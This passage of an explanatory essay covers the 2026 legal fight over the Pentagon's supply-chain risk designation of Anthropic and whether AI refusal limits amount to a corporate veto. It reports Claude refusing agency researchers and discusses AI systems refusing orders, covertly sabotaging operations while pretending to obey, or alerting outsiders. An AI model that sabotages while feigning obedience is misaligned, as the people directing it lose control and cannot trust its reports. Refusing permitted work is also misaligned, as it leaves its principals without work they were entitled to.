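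Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to two court cases.

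| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must intend harm | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The government won, 2–1 |

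Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the appeals court thought Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. People might die if the AI refused to cooperate in battle. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also required malicious intent.

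Lin had given similar evidence much less weight. The refusals she considered came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to it.

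The appeals court's reasoning could affect every proposal to build refusals into AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. But Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain military operations. By that reasoning, a defence secretary could exclude a system because its developer had trained it to refuse orders to attack parliament. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its aims.

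Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and so does the California injunction against the other designation.

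### Can a supplier's refusal hold?

Forethought argued in 2025 that some safeguards would be hard to remove because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. In this dispute, the Pentagon indeed never got Anthropic to give up the two limits, and the refusal kept Claude out of some uses. But the government could still pursue those uses with AI from other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many of those suppliers had never raised such concerns.

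Refusing was also risky for Anthropic, which told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company argues the appeals court's decision exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A smaller supplier might give in before any judge heard its case.

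Anthropic had some leverage. The day after the formal designation, the official who had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If the staff of every leading developer refused to build a system for domestic repression, a government would struggle to replace them until AI could do their jobs.

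### A veto for unelected executives

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The objection does not depend on his motives. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance might later refuse to help defend an ally or collect a tax that its owners dislike. If one company's AI ran much of an army, the company's chief executive could have more power over the use of force than any general. A refusal during a battle could also kill soldiers relying on the system.

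Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

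Part of the answer is that Anthropic was declining to sell something. It had no way to stop an operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose any supplier. But if, as the department said, Anthropic had told it that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit, that arrangement would be much closer to a veto.

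According to this answer, a contract can do little. A supplier's refusal gives the public little protection if the government can easily replace the supplier, but a company that the government cannot replace has the veto that Hegseth complained about. Forethought accepts some company veto power and recommends contracts that let both companies and governments veto especially dangerous uses.

A better solution is for elected legislatures to write the limits and for courts to interpret them. A machine that refused to fire on parliament would then be following a public law, like a soldier who refuses a plainly illegal order. A company that removed the refusal would be breaking that law. Under a clause that permits "all lawful uses", by contrast, the government's own lawyers would usually decide first what was lawful.

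How an AI system refuses an order also matters. An open refusal leaves people free to carry out the order themselves, a choice they lose if the system pretends to obey and sabotages the operation. Forethought wants AI to go further and alert independent people if someone asks it for help with a coup. Such alerts could stop a plot early, but a false alarm about a legitimate operation might do serious harm, so they would need stricter rules than refusals.

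None of this would stop an owner from retraining or replacing a system that refuses. A person with a full copy of a model can often remove its refusals with a little extra training. Forethought replies that safeguards still help if removing them takes time and requires other people's cooperation. Many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, and having to ask engineers to remove a rule against coups would warn others. The Claude models that the Pentagon used had a modest protection of this kind, because changing one meant training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers then tested. A president in a hurry could order them to skip the tests, but would still need their cooperation.

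Congress could turn Anthropic's two limits into law. The limits would then bind every supplier, and no company would have to decide alone how the government may use AI against its own citizens. But the president could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.
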